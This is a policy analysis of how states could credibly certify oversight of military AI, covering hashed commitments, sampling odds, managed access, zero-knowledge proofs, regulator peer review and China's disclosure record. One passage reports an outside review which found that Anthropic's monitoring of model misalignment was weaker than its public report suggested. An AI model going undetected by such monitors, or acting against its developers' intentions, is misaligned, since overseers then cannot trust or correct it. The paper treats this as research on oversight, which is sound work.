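If 5% of the records are false, readers who open 60 have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, because 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ is 0.954. If only 1% are false, the chance falls to 45%, and readers would have to open 299 records to get back to 95%. Opening 60 works about as well in an archive of 100,000 records as in one of 1,000. It works slightly better in an archive of a few hundred, because readers do not draw the same record twice.

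This calculation assumes that readers recognise a false record when they open one. If they recognise only half, the chance of catching one with 60 openings drops from 95% to 78%. A commitment proves that nobody has changed a record, but the record may have been false from the start.

Perry argues that nuclear powers keep their internal warhead records accurate because a false inventory could lead them to lose a weapon. An official who invents a drone review takes a much smaller risk, so an independent witness would help. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, warn that an AI developer could make consistent commitments to computations that never happened, so they add a device that records network traffic. For a weapons review, the company that runs the test range could commit to its own log of the same day's tests. Readers who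 opened both the log and the review record could compare them.

### Records that nobody committed

Random openings cannot find what the state left out, and neither can visits that start from the review office's own list. If a state commits 1,000 truthful review records but also puts 50 weapons into service without review, readers could open all 1,000 records and find nothing wrong. Nuclear safeguards designed around declared facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023).

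Philippe and colleagues offer a partial remedy. Their scheme has an entry for each of 151,200 points on a map grid of North Korea, although they expect only 100 to 200 sites. Each entry either records a site or states that there is none. If American intelligence suspects a site at a particular point, North Korea can open that entry to show whether it declared one there. If it did not, a special inspection follows. By omitting a site, North Korea would therefore make a specific false statement that it could not quietly correct.

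For military AI, each place could be a drone's serial number and contain a reference to a review file, an exemption or a statement that the drone has no AI. A neighbour that recovered a crashed drone could then ask the state to open the place for that drone's serial number. The remedy is less useful for targeting software that an army writes for itself, because a rival would not know which number to ask about.

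### Managed access

Some records are too sensitive to hand over, but a host may be willing to show them under restrictions, an arrangement called managed access. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out rules for challenge inspections, which a state can request when it suspects another of breaking the treaty. Under these rules, the host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit sample analysis to whether certain chemicals are present. It may also have inspectors choose a set number of buildings to enter instead of seeing them all.

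In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that it is not using the hidden areas and objects for anything related to the suspected breach. It might lift part of a cover, or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. But no state has ever requested a challenge inspection, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note, so these rules have never been tested in a real dispute.

A review office could redact a drone's range and sensor data from a test report and leave the dates and signatures visible. Readers could also ask questions from an agreed list, such as "Did the testers set the pass mark before the first test?" and "Did this version meet it?" The host would answer yes or no, and could reveal a single line to support an answer.

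Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret if readers choose the questions freely. A reader who asks whether the error rate is below 50%, then below 25% or 75%, and so on, can work out the rate to within a percentage point in about seven questions. The parties should therefore agree on the list of questions in advance and allow only one about each number.

In the 2021 CSET study, Mittelsteadt suggested a similar approach for software. Inspectors would examine only the part of a drone that releases weapons and the route by which commands reach it, and would keep a fingerprint of the code to detect later changes. This work is now mostly of historical interest. Mittelsteadt presented it as a list of possibilities, doubted that existing systems could easily be divided this way, and thought that specialised chips might make most AI systems recognisable within five years. Much of the later research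 concerns data centres.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a reader that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Suppose a colour-blind inspector holds a red ball in one hand and a green ball in the other and cannot tell them apart. The inspector hides the balls, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the host whether they were swapped. A host who can see the difference will always answer correctly, while one who is bluffing has a 50% chance each time and less than one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. The inspector becomes convinced that the balls differ but never learns which one is red.

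Scientists have designed physical methods that would help inspectors verify nuclear warheads without learning their design. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Nuclear Science* describes a protocol by Alexander Glaser, Robert Goldston and Boaz Barak. The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* summarises a method by Scott Kemp and colleagues that would reject fake warheads without revealing the structure or composition of real ones.

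For review records, the parties would turn an oversight rule into a calculation, which might check that three different offices signed, that the legal review came before fielding and that the error rate was below the limit. The state could then prove, without revealing the names, dates or error rate, that a committed record passes. Perry's system attaches a proof of this kind to each warhead entry, which can show, for example, that a journey took a permitted length of time. But a record can still pass if an official enters a false error rate.

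Much of oversight also depends on judgment, which is harder to prove in this way. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove that no method can keep the data hidden for every check that needs an answer from outside the calculation, such as a doctor's opinion or a laboratory test. This holds however much extra work the verifier does. The verifier may have to ask the expert directly to make sure the state has not invented the answer, and the question can reveal the secret. For instance, a rival could not ask a reviewer whether a drone leaves enough room for human judgment without first learning how the drone works.

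Having the expert digitally sign each answer solves this problem. The state can then prove that it holds a signed favourable judgment without revealing the question. Readers would have to trust the expert, so the choice of expert matters more than the mathematics of the proof.

### How ready the tools are

States could start using commitments now, because these need only standard hash functions, ordinary computers and an agreed record format. Proofs about an AI model's own computations are less advanced. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour) takes nearly 15 minutes. Proving one step of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Checking the finished proof takes seconds.

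The method is improving quickly. Xia and colleagues also list a company's result for a 31-billion-parameter model, at 53 word fragments a second on one chip. But *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it studied offered such proofs as a product, and rated the method as still needing research and development. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's account of a research meeting in May, describes real-time proofs for the most advanced models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

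Proving how a developer trained a model is harder still. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that existing methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. They propose that developers commit to intermediate results during training and later prove only random samples, which they estimate would add about 2% to 10% to the developer's training costs. They expect a working proof of concept to take about three years from June 2026 and list 13 problems that researchers still have to solve.

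Another option is confidential computing, in which a chip runs code in a protected area and signs a statement of what it ran. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected a piece of code together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it to protect state secrets from the United States or China. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment that detailed checks on a computing job are not yet possible without seeing the customer's code or data.

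For the most sensitive cases, Harack suggests combining commitments with a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a similar system, which would examine random samples of committed records on computers cut off from any network and use zero-knowledge proofs later if they become the better choice. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes an AI reviewer that reads secret files and releases only a non-sensitive result. Both sides would have to trust the AI, which may be as hard as agreeing on a human reviewer.

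Most of this research concerns data centres with thousands of chips, but a drone may run its targeting model on one small processor. A certificate drafted now should therefore rely on commitments and managed access, and leave room to add proofs about the models later.

### When oversight data reveals capability

A military might object that even data about its reviewers would help an enemy. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) explains how this could happen with reports on AI training. A rival might work out how often a laboratory runs experiments from a series of harmless-looking totals, especially if it combined them with satellite images, power use and job advertisements. It could also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI.

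The same is true of weapons reviews. If State A, the imaginary country in the sample return, opened nine reviews of autonomous weapons one year and 30 the next, its neighbours could expect a wave of new weapons. A sudden rise in waivers might suggest that it was preparing for war. Test limits are more dangerous to release, because an enemy who learns a drone has never passed a test in snow can wait for snow. An opened record can also reveal something about a closed one. In an example from Perry, Russia learns that a warhead was in maintenance in Texas, and can work out from the treaty's rules where it was at the previous entry.

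States can reduce these risks, but each method costs readers some information:

- **Delay:** State A could publish its 2027 counts in 2030, when they would be less useful to an enemy. If it committed to them in 2027, it could not change them in the meantime. But readers would wait three years for evidence about software that the army might already have replaced.
- **Ranges:** Outside the cyber category, State A's reviewers approved 12 systems and refused one. If it reported only "6 to 20 decisions" and "1 to 5 refusals", the refusal rate could be anywhere from 5% to 83%. It would do better to report a rate of "under 10%" and leave out the number of decisions.
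- **Aggregation:** A total of six waivers over three years hides the timing of each one. Readers could not tell whether the state granted two a year or all six in the month before a war.
- **Empty records:** A state could commit 1,024 records every year and leave most of them blank to hide the true number. If 200 were real and 10 of those were false, 60 random openings would catch a false one only about 45% of the time. The share of blanks in the sample would also let readers estimate the true number.

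Daley recommends that the parties specify what each reporting channel could reveal beyond the claim itself, test each channel against repeated questions, and limit how long anyone keeps the data. But Daley warns that the trade-off between transparency and security can become a vicious circle, in which doubts about compliance lead rivals to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Governments have to judge how much doubt they should accept, because no formula can settle it.

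For most states, the objection is a good reason to keep test limits secret but a weak one for withholding all review counts. Rivals can often partly infer the pace of reviews from budgets and contracts already, and a delayed or rounded figure adds little to what their intelligence services know.

### Two evidence packages

State A might make one claim about safe practice and one about restraint:

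- **Safety claim:** "In 2027 no loitering munition entered service until an office outside the program had reviewed its tests."
- **Restraint claim:** "In 2027 an operator approved each target before our drones attacked."

The restraint claim is close to one that was graded "poor" earlier, because the state keeps the only logs. Altmann (2024) argues in *Verification Is Possible* that secure records can help prove that a human controlled an attack by an uncrewed vehicle. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann would combine such measures with routine inspections and national intelligence. The package below has no routine inspections, so it provides weaker evidence than their combination would.

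| | Safety claim | Restraint claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Publish at once** | The rule, and the office's budget and staff numbers | The rule, and the types of drone it covers |
| **Commit** | Each review file on the day it closes; a list linking every drone's serial number to a file | The operator's screen, command and time for each attack, under one combined fingerprint a day, even on days without attacks |
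| **Publish a year later** | Refusal rate and number of waivers, in ranges; short incident summaries | Number of attacks, in ranges; failures of the recording equipment |
| **Open to agreed readers** | The files for 60 drones, drawn by lot from the serial numbers | The records of 20 attacks that outsiders observed |
| **Answer yes or no** | "Did the army field the version that passed the tests?" | "Was the operator's link working when the drone attacked?" |
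| **Keep secret** | Error rates, test limits and code | Tactics, sensor quality and operators' locations |
| **What it could miss** | A drone missing from the list; a reviewer who approves everything | An attack that no outsider saw; an operator who approves without looking |

To check the restraint claim, readers should start with attacks that victims, journalists or other governments reported, because the state could leave an attack out of its own records. If one attack in ten had no operator's approval, a random sample of 20 would have an 88% chance of including at least one. But the attacks that outsiders notice are not a random sample, and those in remote areas may be the most likely to lack approval. The daily fingerprint also gives the state up to a day to fake an approval.

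If jamming cuts off a drone's contact with its operator and the drone then chooses a target, there is also no approval to record. State A might argue that the operator had approved the target area before launch, so the certificate must specify whether approving an area counts as approving "each target".

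## Having outsiders review the overseers

Someone qualified has to judge the evidence about a country's oversight. Outside certification is a middle course between self-certification and international inspection, because reviewers assess the office that regulates the weapons and do not need to examine the weapons themselves. Governments already review one another's regulators in civil aviation and nuclear power, and some European armed forces do the same for military aircraft.

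### Audits of aviation regulators

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has audited national aviation regulators since 1999. Its teams, which include auditors nominated by member states, examine eight elements of a state's oversight, including its aviation law, the training of its inspectors and how it resolves safety problems. For audits in 2022–2024, they drew on a list of 790 questions. A state's score is the percentage of applicable questions on which it is rated satisfactory. If ICAO cannot get enough evidence of compliance, it issues a finding, which it closes only after checking evidence that the state has fixed the problem.

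ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* states that 187 of 193 member states have been audited. The six exceptions are Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu and Yemen, so rivals such as the United States, China and Russia have all been audited.

States do better at writing rules than at enforcing them. In ICAO's safety audits, they averaged 78% on legislation in 2024 but only 57% on resolving safety problems, up just two points in ten years. A review of military AI oversight would probably find the same pattern. If 90 of its 100 questions were about written rules, an office that had never stopped a weapon could score 90%. ICAO also calculates a separate score for licensing, surveillance and resolving problems, and a military review should likewise score enforcement separately.

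In repeat audits over ten years, 50 scores rose, by an average of 21 points, and 39 fell, by an average of 15. ICAO credits its audits for the overall rise, though states that know the questions in advance may also have learned how to answer them.

ICAO's most serious finding, a "significant safety concern", means that a state's oversight is inadequate, not necessarily that any airline is unsafe (ICAO, *Safety Audit Results*). All member states can see the technical details. ICAO leaves penalties, which can be severe, to other governments. After ICAO raised a concern about Thailand in 2015, the United States downgraded the country's safety rating, which limited Thai airlines' American flights. Thailand brought in British advisers, and ICAO lifted the concern in October 2017 (Flight Safety Foundation, *ICAO Lifts Thailand's Safety 'Red Flag'*, 2017). ICAO identified a concern in Haiti in 2012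 but did not announce that the country had resolved the immediate risk until 2019 (ICAO, bulletin to members, 2019).

The United States also audits foreign regulators itself. In October 2026 it found 21 gaps in Mexico's air safety oversight, and if Mexico does not close them by December, its airlines could lose the right to add flights to the United States (*US Audit Flags 21 Gaps in Mexico Air Safety*, The Rio Times, 2026). An army that failed a review would not face a similar commercial loss.

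Russia's case shows how a rival may respond to a bad finding. Russia scored 81% in an audit in 2014–2015. In June 2022 ICAO raised a concern about aircraft on both the Russian register and another country's. The Chicago Convention does not allow an aircraft to be validly registered in two states at once (ICAO, 2022). ICAO gave Russia 90 days to resolve the matter before making the concern public. The Russian Federation's *ICAO Policies and Procedures for Assigning the Significant Safety Concern Status (SSC)* (2025) called the finding political and complained that ICAO had made it without an on-site audit.

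The complaint about the audit is weak, because anyone can check for double registration by comparing registers. Russia's better argument was that the public warning covered the airworthiness of its whole fleet, even though thousands of its aircraft had only one registration. A reviewer of military AI should therefore specify which systems a finding affects, as far as secrecy allows.

ICAO discloses less about its audits of airport and airline security, whose details could help an attacker. Other member states see only two charts on a secure website, according to ICAO's *Limited Transparency and Significant Security Concerns*. One shows how well the audited state oversees security, and the other shows how far it complies with the standards. Military AI reviewers could report this way, though a rival state would then have to trust their judgment.

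### Peer review of nuclear safety

Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, governments review one another. The treaty covers land-based civil power plants and requires each state to report every three years, according to Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR (2026). Other parties read the report and send written questions. The state answers them, then presents its report to a group that includes countries with large nuclear programs and countries with none. Reviewers see the state's report and answers, but the process does not include a visit to its plants.

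By the April 2026 meeting, parties had answered all but 79 of 5,481 written questions, according to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026). The groups identified 164 challenges and made 57 suggestions. Thirteen of the 98 parties sent no report, but none of the thirteen has a nuclear power plant. The countries with the most to report took part, whereas many of the largest military spenders did not report their spending to the UN.

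After a bad finding, a state gets no score or penalty, but it has to describe its progress in its next report, due by 2029 in this case. Each group must agree on its review by consensus, and the reviewed state belongs to the group, so it can probably soften harsh wording. By the time of the meeting, only 12 parties had posted their reports on the IAEA's website. The other reports were due to appear there 90 days later, unless a state objected to publishing its own.

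Rival states took part in the review, including the United States and China, India and Pakistan, and Russia and Ukraine, which were at war. Russia tried to report on the Zaporizhzhia plant, which it occupies. Britain replied in its *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) that only Ukraine was entitled to do so. The final report mentioned the disagreement in a footnote, and the review went ahead. Canada's nuclear regulator, CNSC, describes working with like-minded countries to have the war's effects on nuclear safety discussed in several groups. The reviewers were therefore also pursuing diplomatic aims, even if their safety concerns were real.

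A military AI review could borrow the written questions but should drop the consensus rule. If reviewers disagree, they should each publish an opinion.

### Recognition between military aviation authorities

The aviation audits and nuclear reviews do not cover the armed forces, but European armed forces have let foreign officials assess their aviation regulators. In November 2008 the 26 states taking part in the European Defence Agency set up a forum of military airworthiness authorities, the offices that decide whether military aircraft are safe to fly (Aerospace, *Harmonising Military Airworthiness*, 2015).

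One authority can "recognise" another, which means accepting its oversight as good enough to rely on. The assessors work through a common set of questions, which takes up more than 90 pages of the European Defence Agency's *EMAD R* (2025). Almost half of those pages concern the authority itself, and the rest cover inspection, production and aircraft certification. If the assessors are satisfied, the two sides can sign an agreement and issue a certificate. The previous edition, *EMAD R* (2023), also provides for suspending or withdrawing recognition.

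In 2015 Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain set out to recognise one another's military airworthiness authorities within about a year, because all four fly the Typhoon and each could avoid repeating the others' checks. An authority that fails review loses that saving. Kourousis, in *Harmonising and standardising military airworthiness in Europe*, credits the agency's work with 15 years of progress, but says the particular ways military aircraft operate have made common standards harder to reach.

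The method has spread beyond Europe. The UAE Ministry of Defence's *UAEMAD R Recognition Process* (2023) follows much the same steps. But searches found no case of rivals recognising each other, and because rivals rarely share aircraft, they would gain less from recognition. Rivals could still use the same questions. A published set for military AI might cover who can overrule the reviewing office, how many engineers it employs and what happened after its last refusal.

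### NATO's unfinished standard

NATO's defence ministers set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in October 2022, with a nominee from each member state, according to CADE's *NATO establishes review board to govern responsible use of AI*. The board began work on a certification standard in February 2023 and was due to finish by the end of that year (NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023)). The standard was to turn NATO's principles, such as reliability and traceability, into checks and quality controls for new AI projects.

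Searches found no published standard and no announcement that the board had finished or abandoned it. The latest mention found was in a staff presentation from May 2024, *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), which lists the board among the alliance's AI policies. NATO may have completed the work without publishing it. Even then, the standard would have certified projects rather than the national offices that oversee them, and no rival would have taken part. If allies with shared principles could not publish a standard on time, rivals should expect to need years.

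### What a reviewer learned from withheld examples

The best recent evidence on what fuller access adds comes from an outside review of a company's report. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its AI models and keeps a fuller version for internal use. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes read the internal version for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, and wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had concluded that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

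Examples that Anthropic left out of its public report made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report alone could not have discovered this. Outside reviewers learned it from a single document, in a review they called "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

METR had much more access for a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In its related *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

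METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether any finding depended on the redacted material. A state could offer a reviewer the same terms without revealing military secrets.

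Other parts of the case apply less well to armies. Anthropic agreed to the review, and a company that expected a damning result might have refused. Both organisations are American, so Anthropic did not have to show its secrets to a foreign government. A company may also hope that an outside review will reassure customers and regulators, whereas an army has no customers and can often use secrecy laws to silence a reviewer. Although the case is good evidence that a public account can look better than the full one, it is weak evidence that an army would allow a review that could reveal such a difference.

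### Who could review military AI oversight

| Reviewer | Trust | Competence | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A neutral state** | Fair, if both sides consider it neutral and it does not depend on either for trade or protection | Uncertain, because few neutral states have much advanced military AI | Moderate: its own spies may be curious, and others may target it |
| **A mixed panel**, with one member chosen by the state, one by the rival and one by both | Best, because the rival can ask its own nominee | Good, if the members are engineers and regulators rather than diplomats | Worst: the rival's nominee will report home |
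| **Cleared experts**, to whom the reviewed state has given access to secrets | Poor, because the state can choose them and prosecute them | Best, because they can read complete files | Least |
| **The international body's staff** | Fair, though a state that fails may call them political, as Russia did with ICAO | Poor at first, unless governments lend specialists | Moderate: specialists on loan go home afterwards |

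Any reviewer who holds secrets becomes a target for attackers. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March 2026, then probed its systems and tried to reach internal data in May. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive. A reviewer of military AI would attract more capable attackers, so it should read files on the host's premises and take no copies.

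The most promising arrangement combines cleared experts with a mixed panel. The panel would choose the questions and pick the files at random. The experts would read those files in full and give the panel yes-or-no answers, with redacted documents where possible. They would also have to say whether any answer depended on something the panel could not see. The rival's nominee could then influence the review without learning how a weapon works. But the experts could still lie, so the panel should also question the office's staff directly.

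#### Would rivals accept any of them?

Rivals might reject every reviewer in the table. The United States and Russia voted against even three days of informal talks on military AI, and none of the arrangements above involves rivals reviewing each other's armed forces. The nuclear reviews show only that countries at war with each other can keep taking part in a review of civil plants.

However, a state can invite a reviewer without its rival's consent, and the rival can learn something from the review without fully trusting the reviewer. Suppose the rival thinks the state's oversight has a 60% chance of being sound, and that an honest reviewer would pass 95% of sound oversight offices and 30% of poor ones. A pass from a reviewer known to be honest would raise the rival's estimate to 83%. If the rival thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the state controls the reviewer, and that a controlled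 reviewer would pass any office, a pass would still raise the estimate to 73%. In the earlier example, which also started from 60%, an unchecked certificate raised the estimate only to 62.5%.

A state may have a good reason to refuse a mixed panel, because the rival's nominee could be a spy. It has much less reason to refuse experts it has cleared itself, who would publish only a verdict and a note on what they had to leave out. If it refuses them too, a rival can reasonably suspect that the state expects to fail the review.

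## Obtaining disclosure from China

The United States has published its main rules on autonomous weapons since 2012, whereas China has published principles for military AI but hardly any rules. If certification required the same information from both countries, China would therefore have to disclose more new information. Chinese officials object to disclosing capabilities, but China has accepted other kinds of scrutiny, including hundreds of chemical weapons inspections.

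### Principles and disclosure in Chinese documents

China made its first proposal for regulating military AI in December 2021, at a UN conference on conventional weapons. Its disarmament ambassador, Li Song, said that no state had submitted a paper of this kind there before (Xinhua (2021)). The *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021)) goes further than the American-led Political Declaration in one respect. It holds that weapons "must be under human control" and asks countries to try to ensure that people can suspend them at any time.

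The table separates the principles in four Chinese documents from what each offers to disclose.

| Document | Principles for military AI | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| **Position paper, 2021** | Human control, accountability, operator training and regulation by level of risk | Policy dialogue with states, companies and researchers |
| **Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023** | One sentence asking countries to be prudent and responsible | Exchange of information on AI governance in general |
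| **Submission to the UN, 2025** | Human control, tests based on risk, and domestic rules that suit "national conditions" | Further exchanges about China's principles |
| **Arms-control white paper, 2025** | Human control, ultimate human responsibility and no AI arms race | No reports on military AI |

Most of the principles describe what "countries" should do, not what the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, does. *China's Defense Ministry calls for 'prudent and responsible' approach to AI* (Jiang, 2023) reports that the defence ministry's spokesman, Wu Qian, used similar language in November 2023. The Chinese text in Geopolitechs' *China's National Defense Ministry pledges to regulate military use of AI* expresses a willingness to work with others to keep weapons always under human control, but contains no claim that every PLA weapon is under human control now.

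China's definition of unacceptable autonomous weapons may also be narrow. In a working paper, China (2022) asked states to balance humanitarian concerns against legitimate defence and to respect one another's security needs. It described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal weapons that act without human control throughout a mission, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and learn to exceed what people expect of them. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, China could field thousands of drones that pick their own targets but can be stopped, and still truthfully certify that it has no unacceptable autonomous weapons.

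### Intentions before capabilities

China's official argument against disclosing capabilities is clearest on nuclear weapons. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025) says that each country should decide voluntarily what to disclose, in line with its own conditions. It describes openness about "intentions and policies" as the most useful kind at present, and gives China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first as the main example. *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (Rust, 2025) says that more detailed nuclear transparency was "never likely".

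Chinese scholars have explained why openness might favour the stronger side. Li Bin, a nuclear expert at Tsinghua University, has argued that a small nuclear force deters an attack partly because the attacker cannot be sure of destroying all of it. If a country hides 20 missile launchers among 200 sites and an enemy destroys 100 of the sites at random, about ten launchers survive. If the country publishes the launchers' locations, the enemy can destroy all 20. A stronger country with 400 launchers at known sites would still have 300 after the same attack.

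This argument applies to some information about military AI. An army that relies on one type of drone has more to lose by revealing a fault in it than an army with ten types. But the argument is weaker for evidence about oversight. If China reported that its reviewers had rejected a tenth of the weapons they examined, the United States would not learn how to defeat the rest. China is also the world's second-largest military spender, so it can't claim to be the weaker side against most of its neighbours.

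American officials usually reply that intentions can change faster than forces, since a government can abandon a no-first-use promise in minutes but needs years to build missiles. They also point to China's nuclear build-up. China has long said it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum it needs, but the Pentagon estimates that its stockpile grew from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads in 2024. In 2021 outside researchers using satellite images found fields of new missile silos that China had not announced. Japan complains in its yearly defence white papers that China discloses too little about its spending and aims.

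The build-up does not prove that China lied about its policy, because its officials could argue that the minimum rises as American missile defences improve. But a rival can predict little from a policy that fits both 200 warheads and 600. The Pentagon's requirement for "appropriate" human judgment has the same weakness.

China can also accuse the United States of being unclear about its intentions. China sent the other four recognised nuclear powers a draft treaty on mutual no-first-use in 1994 and called for such a treaty again in July 2024. The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first.

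### What China has disclosed before

China published ten defence white papers between 1998 and 2019. The 2013 edition gave the number of people in the army's mobile units, the navy and the air force. In November 2025, the government published its first white paper on arms control in 20 years. It still listed the number of defence white papers as ten, so none had appeared for more than six years.

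#### The arms register and Taiwan

China filed reports with the UN Register of Conventional Arms for the register's first five years, then stopped. It objected that the United States had begun listing arms sales to Taiwan, which Beijing considers a Chinese province. China resumed reporting in 2007, after the United States had stopped listing those sales, leaving a gap from 1997 to 2005.

The same dispute could disrupt an AI return that covers systems received from abroad, as the earlier sample form does. In 2024 the United States approved the sale of up to 291 armed Altius drones to Taiwan. If it reported these as exports of AI-enabled weapons, China might withdraw again. Leaving them out would probably keep China in the system, but these drones might be used in the war both sides fear most. The parties should settle this before the first returns are due, perhaps by having suppliers report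 totals without naming recipients.

#### Military spending

In its 2025 white paper, the Chinese government says it has reported its military spending to the UN every year since 2007, although the UN had not listed a report from it by July 2025.

China's official defence budget for 2024 was about 1.67 trillion yuan, or roughly $230 billion, while SIPRI estimated its military spending at $314 billion. The gap shows how much a state can leave out of an accurate return by choosing a narrow definition. It isn't evidence that the official figure is false, since SIPRI counts more items.

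#### Chemical inspections

China's record on chemical weapons is much more open. By the end of 2024 it had accepted 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it says is more than any other party. Of these, 508 were at civilian industrial sites. Many of the rest probably concerned weapons that Japan abandoned in China during the Second World War. China also supports a binding agreement to verify the ban on biological weapons.

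These examples suggest that China does not oppose inspection on principle. It has accepted inspectors under a treaty that also binds its rivals, mostly at sites where they were unlikely to see advanced weapons. *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* (Mokry, 2025) describes China's approach to transparency as selective.

#### Texts on military AI

China endorsed the short call to action from the first summit on responsible military AI, in The Hague in 2023. It did not join the American-led Political Declaration or endorse the documents from the Seoul and A Coruña summits. It has participated more at the UN, where it submitted its views in 2025 and has supported a new process on military AI.

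The choice of forum seems to matter to Beijing. The 2025 white paper rejects the idea that rules written by "certain country blocs" can replace universal ones, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) supports discussing an international AI institution within the UN. China is therefore more likely to give a certificate to a UN body than to a group led by the United States. However, it has also declined to support some UN texts, abstaining on the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and on the 2025 resolution about AI in nuclear command.

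### Rules inside the PLA

The PLA answers to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, and the defence ministry mainly handles relations with foreign militaries. Civilian laws often leave military matters to the commission, as the 2021 Data Security Law does with separate rules for military data. A certificate signed only by the foreign ministry would therefore come from officials who may not know what the PLA does and could not order it to change.

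Public evidence about the PLA's own rules is thin and varies in quality:

- **Treaty law:** China is a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, so it has a legal duty to review new weapons. It has not published a detailed account of how it conducts these reviews.
- **Summaries in state media:** In 2022 the Central Military Commission issued regulations on testing military equipment. State media published a summary, but foreigners cannot read the full text, so they cannot tell what it requires for AI.
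- **Policy statements:** In the 2025 white paper, the government "highlights the necessity" of a quality control system and a risk response mechanism for military AI. It does not state that either exists. On nuclear weapons, by contrast, it asserts that China already has strict laws and reliable technical safeguards.
- **Purchasing records:** Researchers at CSET found 343 AI-related contracts in records that PLA units and suppliers had published in 2020. These are good evidence of what the PLA was buying, but not of how anyone tested or approved it.

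The Chinese foreign ministry's list of documents, *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, includes initiatives, an action plan and position papers. The ministry's 2025 submission to the UN, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security*, names no rule that the PLA follows. The PLA may well have detailed internal rules, since an army buying so much AI needs some way to decide what works.

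Publishing a rule might not settle doubts about the people who apply it. In 2024 the Communist Party expelled Li Shangfu, a former defence minister, for taking bribes. He had earlier run the department that oversees the PLA's weapons development and purchasing. A foreign reader would want to know whether the department's testers had ever rejected a weapon with powerful supporters.

An honest Chinese certificate in December 2026 might read:

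Our policy is that weapons using AI must remain under human control and that people bear ultimate responsibility for them. We have a treaty duty to review the legality of new weapons. The Central Military Commission has issued regulations on testing equipment, but we have not published them in full. We consider a quality control system for military AI necessary. We have not published how many AI systems we have reviewed, refused or exempted.

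A foreign reader could confirm that the policy, the treaty and the summary of the regulations exist, but not that anyone had ever tested an AI system.

### Talks with the United States in 2025 and 2026

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. When Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, Xi named AI as one of several areas for cooperation, but they announced no AI agreement. In July 2026, after Trump said he and Xi would discuss AI, China's foreign ministry offered to carry out what the leaders had already agreed on AI (Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026)).

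China and the United States began a new dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, at a summit in Washington, they agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, hold a dialogue on AI in November and sign a memorandum on military crisis communications (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy point out in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit produced no formal AI agreement.

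In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had begun work on the new round of AI talks with China. He described the channel as a way for either side to warn promptly of a serious incident, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). But neither government had explained who would staff it or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

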